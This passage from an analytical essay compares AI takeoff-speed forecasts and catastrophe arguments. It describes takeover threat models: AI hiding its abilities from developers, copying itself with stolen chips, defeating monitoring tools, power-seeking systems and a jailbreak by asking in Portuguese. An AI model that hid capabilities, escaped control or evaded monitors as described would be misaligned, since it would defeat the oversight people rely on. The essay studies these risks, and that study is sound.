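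Ord warns against finding this reassuring. If automation made progress ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. His theorem rules out only infinite growth, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects that. How sudden a takeoff could be depends on the length of the shortest cycle that still brings a useful gain, which the theorem does not specify.

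### A forecast with retraining included

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the growth model into a forecast. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, from chips and software together, and three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, software alone would have to improve by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress.

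The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress then immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress keeps accelerating after this jump at about 60%, an estimate that depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson's N of five applies only to the cases where progress does keep accelerating. They assume that software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, keeping computing power constant.

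To account for retraining, they replaced N with N + 1 and ran the model again. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. Retraining could raise these chances slightly, because a developer whose progress is slowing can soften the slowdown by letting its training runs get longer again. But their main results, which leave out retraining, also include figures of 57% and 18%, so differences this small may be due to chance.

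The change of one percentage point is weaker evidence that retraining hardly matters than it looks, because the rule that raises N to N + 1 already assumes that runs get shorter in step with progress. In Davidson's spreadsheet, where the developer has already completed a 100-day run when the explosion starts, retraining made the explosion last three times as long. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for training time in their estimate of how fast progress is at the start. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

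Retraining is also short compared with other delays in AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, compares three feedback loops:

- AI improves software, and the main delay is about three months to train a new model.
- AI improves chip technology, and it takes many months to bring the technology into factories and produce a stock of new chips.
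- AI and robots produce more chips, and it takes years to build new factories.

The software loop could therefore start most suddenly, even with retraining. Post-training changes are quicker still, and developers could deploy and test some of them within a day. Forethought expects anyone in a hurry to use up these improvements first, after which training time for new models would limit the speed of progress. This would change how progress is spread over Davidson's sixteen months, because post-training gains would help most in the first few months, when the AI in his spreadsheet improves slowly.

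### Continual training in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, hardly ever stops training its models. Its model Agent-1 helps with AI research. OpenBrain updates Agent-1 so often, with more data or partial retraining, that it is already misleading to say the model "finishes training". By January 2027 the company is training the next model, Agent-2, almost continuously with reinforcement learning. Every day it replaces the weights with a new version, trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, even after allowing for the time that experiments take.

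*AI 2027* still includes long training runs. According to a footnote, OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. Daily updates shorten the cycle to one day for anything that more reinforcement learning can improve, but a new network design or a better pretraining method still needs a new large run. In Ord's terms, the company has one loop with a generation time of a day and another of months. How explosive the result is depends on how much the daily loop can achieve before it needs a new base model.

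Ordinary practice with released models is different. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a model's weights in big chunks before release and then freeze them, so praise or criticism in a chat doesn't change them. This is consistent with the scenario, in which the daily updates go to a model the company uses internally.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that its forecasting model now simulates the leading developer's training run explicitly, because a developer has to train a model before it can benefit from better software. The change produced "a somewhat slower takeoff" and reduced the chance of a very fast one. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspects that real AI research contains steps that must happen in sequence and that no model includes, so he also prevents the takeoff from finishing in less than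 six months in a quarter of his simulations. His colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland still expect a faster takeoff than the model gives, Lifland mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

This result fits the second view, since adding retraining slowed the takeoff but did not prevent it. However, it comes from a change in assumptions, not from observing an AI system improve itself. Forecasters who accept the view also differ widely about speed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median one in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a research supplement to the scenario.

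### What the models take for granted

Davidson's models and his forecast with Houlden begin after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the systems are doing, check that they are safe or consider legal risks. The agents that Narayanan and Kapoor tested in 2026 were far from full automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold.

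Davidson can reply that doubts about whether AI will ever automate research don't affect his argument, which is that if AI could otherwise produce an explosion, the need to retrain would not stop it. Those doubts do affect the forecast, because the 60% is the chance of rapid progress once automation has happened, and the chance of both is lower. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that weaker AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation arrives, leaving less for the explosion. When they modelled a gradual build-up, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but they attribute this to the more generous values they used for that version.

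Davidson assumes that halving the computation halves the length of the run, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot split training across enough chips. His assumption holds if a better algorithm needs half as many training steps. But if the algorithm instead halves the arithmetic within each step, the time that chips spend exchanging results does not shrink by as much. After several such improvements, communication would take up most of each step, and further savings in arithmetic would barely shorten the run. This would be a physical reason for Ord's minimum cycle length. Neither Davidson's spreadsheets nor the forecast with Houlden includes such a minimum, so both may overestimate the speed of the later stages, when runs would have to be very short.

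Capability also has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the unit chosen. Ord's theorem still holds on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But he adds that some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes becomes infinite once the AI gets every answer right, even if the tasks are narrow and it is worse than people at everything else.

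Davidson's N is more vulnerable, because it counts doublings and the size of a doubling depends on the unit. Davidson and Houlden measure a software improvement by how many extra copies of an AI, working in parallel, would be equally useful. They estimate that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a smarter model, is worth about two doublings in this unit. A developer that halves its training run gives up exactly that gain. By their own conversion, then, retraining should arguably add two doublings instead of one. This would raise the total from five doublings to seven and make the acceleration take 40% longer instead of 20%. The explosion would still happen, but the estimated delay depends heavily on a conversion that both call speculative.

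Data from early in an explosion would not show whether capability would become infinite either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, someone using the standard differential equation might conclude that it would. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, capability would grow as about e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. He thinks it would be more informative to find out how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

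## The view that a different learning method could make sudden improvement possible again

Davidson's 100-day runs and Ord's minimum cycle length both apply to neural networks trained roughly as they are now. People who hold the third view think this method requires months of training on a huge cluster but intelligence in general does not, since human brains learn without a data centre. If someone found a way for AI to do the same, several steps of the five-step argument would fail together, because producing new weights would no longer require long runs or large clusters.

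### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, sets out this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, no matter what training developers add or what software they build around them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns roughly as a brain does.

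Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has worked out.

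He then makes some striking guesses:

- Training such an AI from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.
- That last stretch would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.
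- The new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips, each running constantly at 10^15 FLOP per second, would take about 23 days to do that much computation. This is close to what Byrnes expects, which is a couple of weeks on around ten such chips.

Byrnes's scenario is therefore closer to the classical one in being cheap and hidden than in being fast. Someone still has to train the AI, which takes weeks. The jump is sudden because one training run, or a few, could turn an obscure research project into a superintelligence, without any self-improvement. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is low, so ordinary human effort is enough. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI becoming good at AI research, since an AI with that skill would already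 be good at everything else. The argument that retraining slows every round of self-improvement has little force against this scenario, which doesn't depend on repeated rounds.

Byrnes expects a jump because the new method would not copy people. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess from self-play. Most of the work would go into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond it would take little more. Until then, language models would do almost everything better, so few people would pay attention to the new method. In the sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough this kind of AI would pursue its goals with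 no concern for whether people live or die.

### How much more efficiently people learn

People learn from far fewer words than language models do, by a factor on the order of 100,000. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

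The best-known estimate of the gap in computation is also 100,000-fold, but on a different basis. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, wrote that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". They started from an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood. They assumed that a future model, GPT-6, would use about 10^29 FLOP in training and be as capable as a human. Dividing the second number by the first gives 100,000.

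Both numbers are estimates. The first depends on how one converts neural activity into arithmetic, and the second relies on extrapolating a trend and assuming that the result matches a person. If 10^27 FLOP were enough for human-level ability, the gap would be only 1,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that the brain is the limit. A brain can't reuse the same weights in many places, as a program can, and it receives perhaps 10,000 times less data than would be ideal for a network of its size.

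Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is a fiftieth of Cotra's figure for a human life. If Cotra's figure is closer, training an AI as efficient as a brain would take 1,000 data-centre chips about twelve days. Nobody has that many chips at home, but far more organisations could afford this than can afford a frontier run.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that learning from less data will usually take more computation. Part of the gap between how much data people and AI systems need comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game. This raised the time people needed to finish the game from under two minutes to over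 twenty.

Another part of the gap may come from size. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error L is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. A larger N lowers the second term, so the model can reach the same error with less data. But each piece of data then takes more arithmetic. The brain has around 150 trillion connections. If one connection counts as one weight, that is about 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest current models.

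In simple games, too, systems can learn from less experience by using more computation. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that beat human scores on a set of Atari games after about as much practice as a person gets in two hours, partly by using larger networks. Other systems learn a model of the game and practise inside it, which reduces the real experience they need but takes extra computation. The essay concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer chip can provide.

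Byrnes replied in the comments that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do, not on how little data it needs. He also denied that the comparison with drivers is merely unfair, arguing that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours even after 18 simulated years of playing, reading and watching videos. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but expected them to need more computation.

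Byrnes seems right that current learning methods are missing something. His figure for computation is much harder to accept, because it depends on what the brain is computing, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works. The data gap is better established, but it can't show how much computation a new method would need. A method that needed a thousandth of the data but a thousand times the arithmetic per example would take just as much computation as current methods.

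### Weights that change during use

In continual learning, a model's weights keep updating while people use it, instead of staying frozen after release. A frozen model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, but it loses that ability once the example is no longer in the text it is working on. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn continually. A developer might also find a way to make a language model learn this way.

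Continual learning would let an AI benefit from experience without waiting to be retrained. It could gain new skills within hours, although a new network design would still need its own training run. The computation for learning would be spread over ordinary use, and the total might well be higher. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that such a system would need few real interactions but far more computation for each one.

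Improvement would also be harder to see, because there would be no separate training run with a start and an end, and the computation for learning would be mixed with the computation for answering users. Tests would reveal less too. Byrnes points out that an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

None of this means the improvement would be large, since people also learn every day and usually don't become exceptionally capable. The effect could be much greater if a developer could merge what many copies had learned, which Byrnes lists among the advantages AI could have over brains. Together, a thousand copies would gather almost three years of experience in a day, though much of it might be repetitive.

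As of June 2026, the essay described continual learning in areas that are hard to simulate or check as an unsolved problem. It predicted that a solution would need both a learned model of the world in which the AI can practise and a way to compress recent experience into the weights. Researchers had built such world models for narrow settings. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, by practising in a simulation it had learned. Nobody had shown a learned simulation that covered close to the range of subjects a language model handles. One commenter thought the ingredients for a solution already existed but saw no clear path to using them in frontier models. Another comment noted that a working method can spread quickly, as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did when it became central to training every frontier model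 during 2025.

### Whether weak versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in detail in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*. He doesn't assume that language models will reach superintelligence either, but he expects any new method to be weak and inefficient at first. Developers would combine it with language models and use huge clusters to make up for its faults. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use far more computing power to train a system that automates much of AI research.

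Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example, and Greenblatt used the closely related AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much computation separates skilled from superhuman play. He measured skill in standard deviations among human players. A player two standard deviations above average beats about 98% of the others. Each tenfold increase in computation added perhaps two to four standard deviations, so going from a skilled human to well beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times the computation. But Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once AI matches top human experts. At that rate, the same improvement would take roughly 40,000 times the computation. If the skilled version needed one chip, a superhuman one would need up to 300 chips on the first estimate and a large data centre on the second.

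Byrnes answered that weak versions will exist but won't impress anyone. He thinks the brain's method will do little that language models can't until all its essential parts are in place, so the first version to attract attention will be almost finished. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling remark, whereas a thoughtful person asks what it means.

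Another commenter objected that the brain's method is unlikely to work only when complete, because evolution builds brains through small changes, most of which must have been useful on their own. In reply, someone compared the problem to copying a finished steam engine one part at a time. Inventors improved the engine gradually, but the copy may not run until the last part is in.

The steam engine shows that a late jump is possible, but Greenblatt makes the stronger case about what is likely. A method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. As he points out, a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took years of research to reach their present ability.

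Past advances also suggest that new methods often need scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that save more compute as training gets larger. Even DeepSeek-V3, known for its low training cost, took about 2.8 million chip-hours in its final run, the equivalent of running 2,000 chips for two months. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most effective innovations it examined worked best at scale. Large laboratories are better placed to discover methods like these, because small experiments may not reveal how good they are.

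Byrnes reads the history differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, not counting the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to a new method's limits, so a brain-like method wouldn't spend years at a thousandth of its potential efficiency. He calls the evidence fairly weak and says he has no experience of training language models. He also notes that the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, which favours Greenblatt's view.

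### Whether anyone will find the method soon

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it will take to reproduce. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have not uncovered the cortex's method despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but large companies weren't spending billions to find either first. He replies that money doesn't guarantee speed, since the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

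AI systems might find the method sooner than people would. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson expects automated researchers to achieve efficient learning quickly, partly because human learning shows it is possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks inventing new paradigms is probably "precisely the kind of thing" at which even a very good automated researcher would be weaker. If Davidson is right, the second view could hold first and the third later, with months of slow retraining followed by a method that no longer needs it. The discovery would then probably happen inside a large AI company, where outsiders already expect rapid progress.

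Byrnes's prediction is hard to test early because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. A lack of visible progress therefore counts only slightly against him. It is easier to test his claim that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If a model trained by present methods managed that, there would be much less reason to expect superintelligence to come from a different method.

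Byrnes's view should seem more likely if a small group, using a few chips and no pretrained model, built a system that could learn several unrelated skills as quickly as a person. Passing the driving test he describes, a simulated childhood followed by thirty hours on the road, would be a good example. Further evidence would come from the research and computing needed to bring that system to the level of the best human experts. Months of work on a few hundred chips would support Byrnes, while years of work on ever larger clusters would support Greenblatt.

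## The view that the danger needs only speed, not a sudden or hidden jump

The disputes so far are about whether AI could leap ahead suddenly. People who hold the fourth view think this matters less than it seems, because AI could cause a catastrophe while improving step by step in public. Their argument requires only that AI gain ability and influence faster than people can correct what goes wrong. Ord's example of research that runs at a steady ten times the human pace would meet that condition, even though the pace never rises again.

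### Christiano on slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a definition AI Impacts quotes. Even this slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and Christiano took about 3% as normal.

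*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion of an earlier model by Tom Davidson, compares fast but continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden drops but is too steep to ski down safely. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

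Christiano expects progress to be gradual because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as much effect on the world. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to arrive before AI that is great at it.

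When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky answered that smooth progress in a technology often has abrupt effects. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. He also returned to the uranium pile, where raising the neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 crosses the threshold for growth.

These examples show that continuity guarantees nothing, but not that AI will be an exception to the usual pattern. Christiano had already argued for discounting the chimpanzee example because evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replied that evolution could have stumbled on humans only if a small design change can improve a very wide range of abilities. Christiano didn't rule this out, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*,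 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### How gradual progress could end badly

"Takeoff Speeds" is about timing, and a gradual takeoff could end well. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how one could also end badly, through two stories about a world that uses AI almost everywhere.

He calls one of them "going out with a whimper". It has three premises:

- Trial and error on a huge scale makes AI very good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and less good at reaching the goals behind them, such as less crime.
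- Companies, police forces and legislatures use it anyway, because the measured results are good.
- Human reasoning eventually becomes too weak, compared with these systems, to find and repair the difference.

Police forces then hide their failures and suppress complaints, and investors who try to do good with their profits get advisers who persuade them they are succeeding. People do get richer for a while, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. The story involves plenty of deception, but no secret project, jump in ability or self-improving AI.

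The other story, "going out with a bang", adds that training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good performance is how it gets influence, so training can't easily distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often such systems would arise, but he finds it very plausible that they would arise by default. In the story, they behave well while society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

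Here gradual progress leads to a sudden collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. In Christiano's version, the only thing that must stay hidden is what the systems would do if they had the chance. Everyone can see how capable they are because everyone is using them.

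Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides a similar worry into six premises. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power over humans would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
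2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
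6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The probability that all six premises are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% by May 2022. He doesn't mention self-improvement or a jump in any of the premises, and he writes that he doesn't regard a sudden takeoff as essential to the worry. The premises don't require secrecy either. A system that hides its faults would satisfy the third premise, but so would one whose owners know about the faults and use it anyway.

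Speed matters most to the fifth premise, because slower progress leaves more time to stop the damage. If gradual progress makes that premise half as likely, the total probability also halves.

Carlsmith's argument still depends on AI systems seeking power over people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century.

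If AI does the work better and more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income and have less to spend as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

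In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy but gradually lose their say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Even the worst governments in history depended on human labour, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy run by AI would not need human labour, so it could continue without meeting those needs.

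The only speed this argument needs is for AI to change society faster than institutions adapt. It also needs progress to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared, sometimes unstated, assumption of such accounts. The slower the process, the harder this assumption is to meet, because voters, unions and governments have more time to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would weaken each of these groups. Whether that would happen before the groups acted is an empirical question that can't be settled by describing the incentives.

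The table compares these arguments with the seed AI argument as Yudkowsky and Bostrom made it.

| Argument | Needs self-improvement? | Needs a sudden jump in ability? | Needs secrecy? | Other main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | Yes | Yes, large and fast enough to outrun rivals | Only in Bostrom's account of the takeover | Each round of improvement brings a large return |
| Christiano's "whimper" | No | No | No | AI serves measurable goals at the expense of real ones |
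| Christiano's "bang" | No | No, though the collapse is sudden | Yes, about what AI systems would do if they could | Society can't cope when many AI systems fail together |
| Carlsmith | No | No | No, though it would help | People use AI systems that seek power |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No | Competition punishes those who keep humans in charge |

Long, costly and visible training runs are compatible with every row except the first. High costs might make some of the other outcomes more likely. A company that has spent billions on a model has to sell it widely to earn the money back, and the outcomes in Christiano's stories and *Gradual Disempowerment* all depend on wide use.

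### Whether Yudkowsky's case still needs a jump

Yudkowsky now denies that his own argument depends on a fast takeoff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objected that their case makes little sense without a sudden jump.

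She mainly disputed the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at making a superintelligence safe. She argued that this holds only if present systems differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thought people would get more than one shot. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that it has spent years in between.

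Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Soares, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, can't improve itself much until it has won. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

Harms also distinguished how many attempts people get from how much preparation helps. If astronomers discover an asteroid too late for a second mission, engineers have only one chance to deflect it, however much they have learned from earlier spacecraft, because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, controlling weaker AI is useful practice on an easier problem, but it isn't an attempt at controlling stronger AI.

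In the comments, Collier conceded that she was wrong to say the book needed a classic intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs some radical break between earlier systems and the first one that could take over. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get around its restrictions. One commenter replied that Sable's ability to do this is new but its wish to do so isn't, and quoted the book's claim that AI models had similar thoughts as early as 2024. Another noted that Sable also develops a new way of thinking, which both makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring tools. That looks like a jump, though Harms could reply that the argument doesn't depend on every detail of the story.

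Collier also doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Success would depend on how people respond, with help from their own AI systems, and on slow practical work. For example, biologists told her that the kind of bioengineering described in AI takeover stories would take many rounds of real experiments. She thinks AI could exceed human experts over a wide range of ability and still be unable to defeat humanity on its own.

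Harms is right that having only one shot doesn't require a jump. Small improvements could eventually make AI capable of taking over, and the first failure after that would still be final. But this is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how well prepared people would be by then. Yudkowsky and Soares can justify the near-certainty in their title only if practice on weaker systems is nearly worthless, which is harder to believe if those systems steadily become more like the dangerous one. Collier accepts the milder claim that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, and that claim doesn't depend on a jump.

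### What the argument loses without a jump

Gradual progress helps mainly by letting people learn from the failures of weaker systems and by letting rival developers and their AI systems keep each other in check. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds the advantages less clear-cut but still considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well.

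To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have a 20% chance of fixing a dangerous problem each time it appears. They would fail 80% of the time if they had one opportunity, but only about 11% of the time (0.8^10) if they had ten independent opportunities.

The opportunities may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 50% chance that competition prevents every fix. If it doesn't, each attempt has a 40% chance of working. The average chance per attempt is still 20%, but the chance that all ten fail is now

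0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10 ≈ 0.50

More opportunities help much less if the same obstacle can block them all. The replies to Collier's point mostly describe such obstacles.

Lessons from weaker systems may stop applying just when people need them. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an AI that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would behave well because it would expect to get caught, and that only an AI confident of concealing everything would misbehave. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and earlier tests would give no warning.

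Current systems provide milder evidence. A passage from the book, quoted in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, says that companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. This shows that safety training can fail in situations it didn't cover. But users discovered the failure and everyone survived it, so it is also an example of the kind of learning Collier has in mind. She adds that many other methods of supervision have worked.

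Christiano suggests that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without that clear warning they may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions.

Competition could also prevent people from acting on warnings they do understand. In *What failure looks like*, some countries try to slow down but quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily. Harms mentions a scene in the book in which cautious people prevail for a time, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and less careful people run it. He thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course. Past cases can partly show how quickly governments and companies respond.

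Rivalry between AI systems offers only limited protection. A single system would find it harder to seize everything, but the book also allows for thousands of superhuman systems that all wait until they could successfully turn on humanity. Christiano argues that once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems will have to monitor them, and the same training pressures could make the monitors seek influence too. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as part of the problem because it drives companies and states to replace people.

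Without a sudden or hidden jump, the case for danger depends less on how AI systems learn and more on how companies and states behave under pressure. It can still support serious concern, but it gives much less support to claims that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### What secrecy adds

Most of the gradual arguments don't depend on secrecy, but secrecy would make each opportunity to correct a problem less useful, because someone has to notice the problem first. A developer can hide its progress from the outside world, and an AI can hide its abilities or aims from its developer.

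In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky sketched one possible scenario among many. A company uses an AI to improve itself, gets excited by the result and gives it ten times as much computing power. The staff debate whether to alert someone outside the company and decide against it. The AI then works out that it should hide what it can do, and builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet with stolen chips. The original training could be slow, expensive and easy to see from outside, and the outcome would still surprise everyone.

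Secrecy could also preserve one developer's lead. Long training runs weaken the classical idea that a lead of a few days could be decisive, but a hidden lead could grow for much longer. Suppose one developer's research runs at ten times the normal pace while its rivals continue at the normal pace. It would be a little over two years ahead after three months and nine years ahead after twelve. Rivals who find out after three months can hire its staff, copy its methods or press their governments to intervene. If they find out only after a year, they may no longer be able to catch up.

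Finally, secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting problems. Christiano thinks that if takeoff were fast enough, the basic problems would be the same but would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Customers, competitors, courts and journalists would then see no failures to react to. Only the lab's own staff could step in, and they might have the most to gain from carrying on. Secrecy matters least in the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people lose influence in full view and may not agree that they are losing anything.

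## How long training takes and what it costs, from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Many of the disagreements so far depend on how long a training run takes. With N at three, Davidson's explosion lasted ten months if the initial run took 30 days and sixteen months if it took 100 days. Ord gives no figure for his minimum cycle length. A few developers publish exact figures for their runs, but outsiders have to estimate them for most frontier models.

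### How long pretraining runs last

Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by training compute. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

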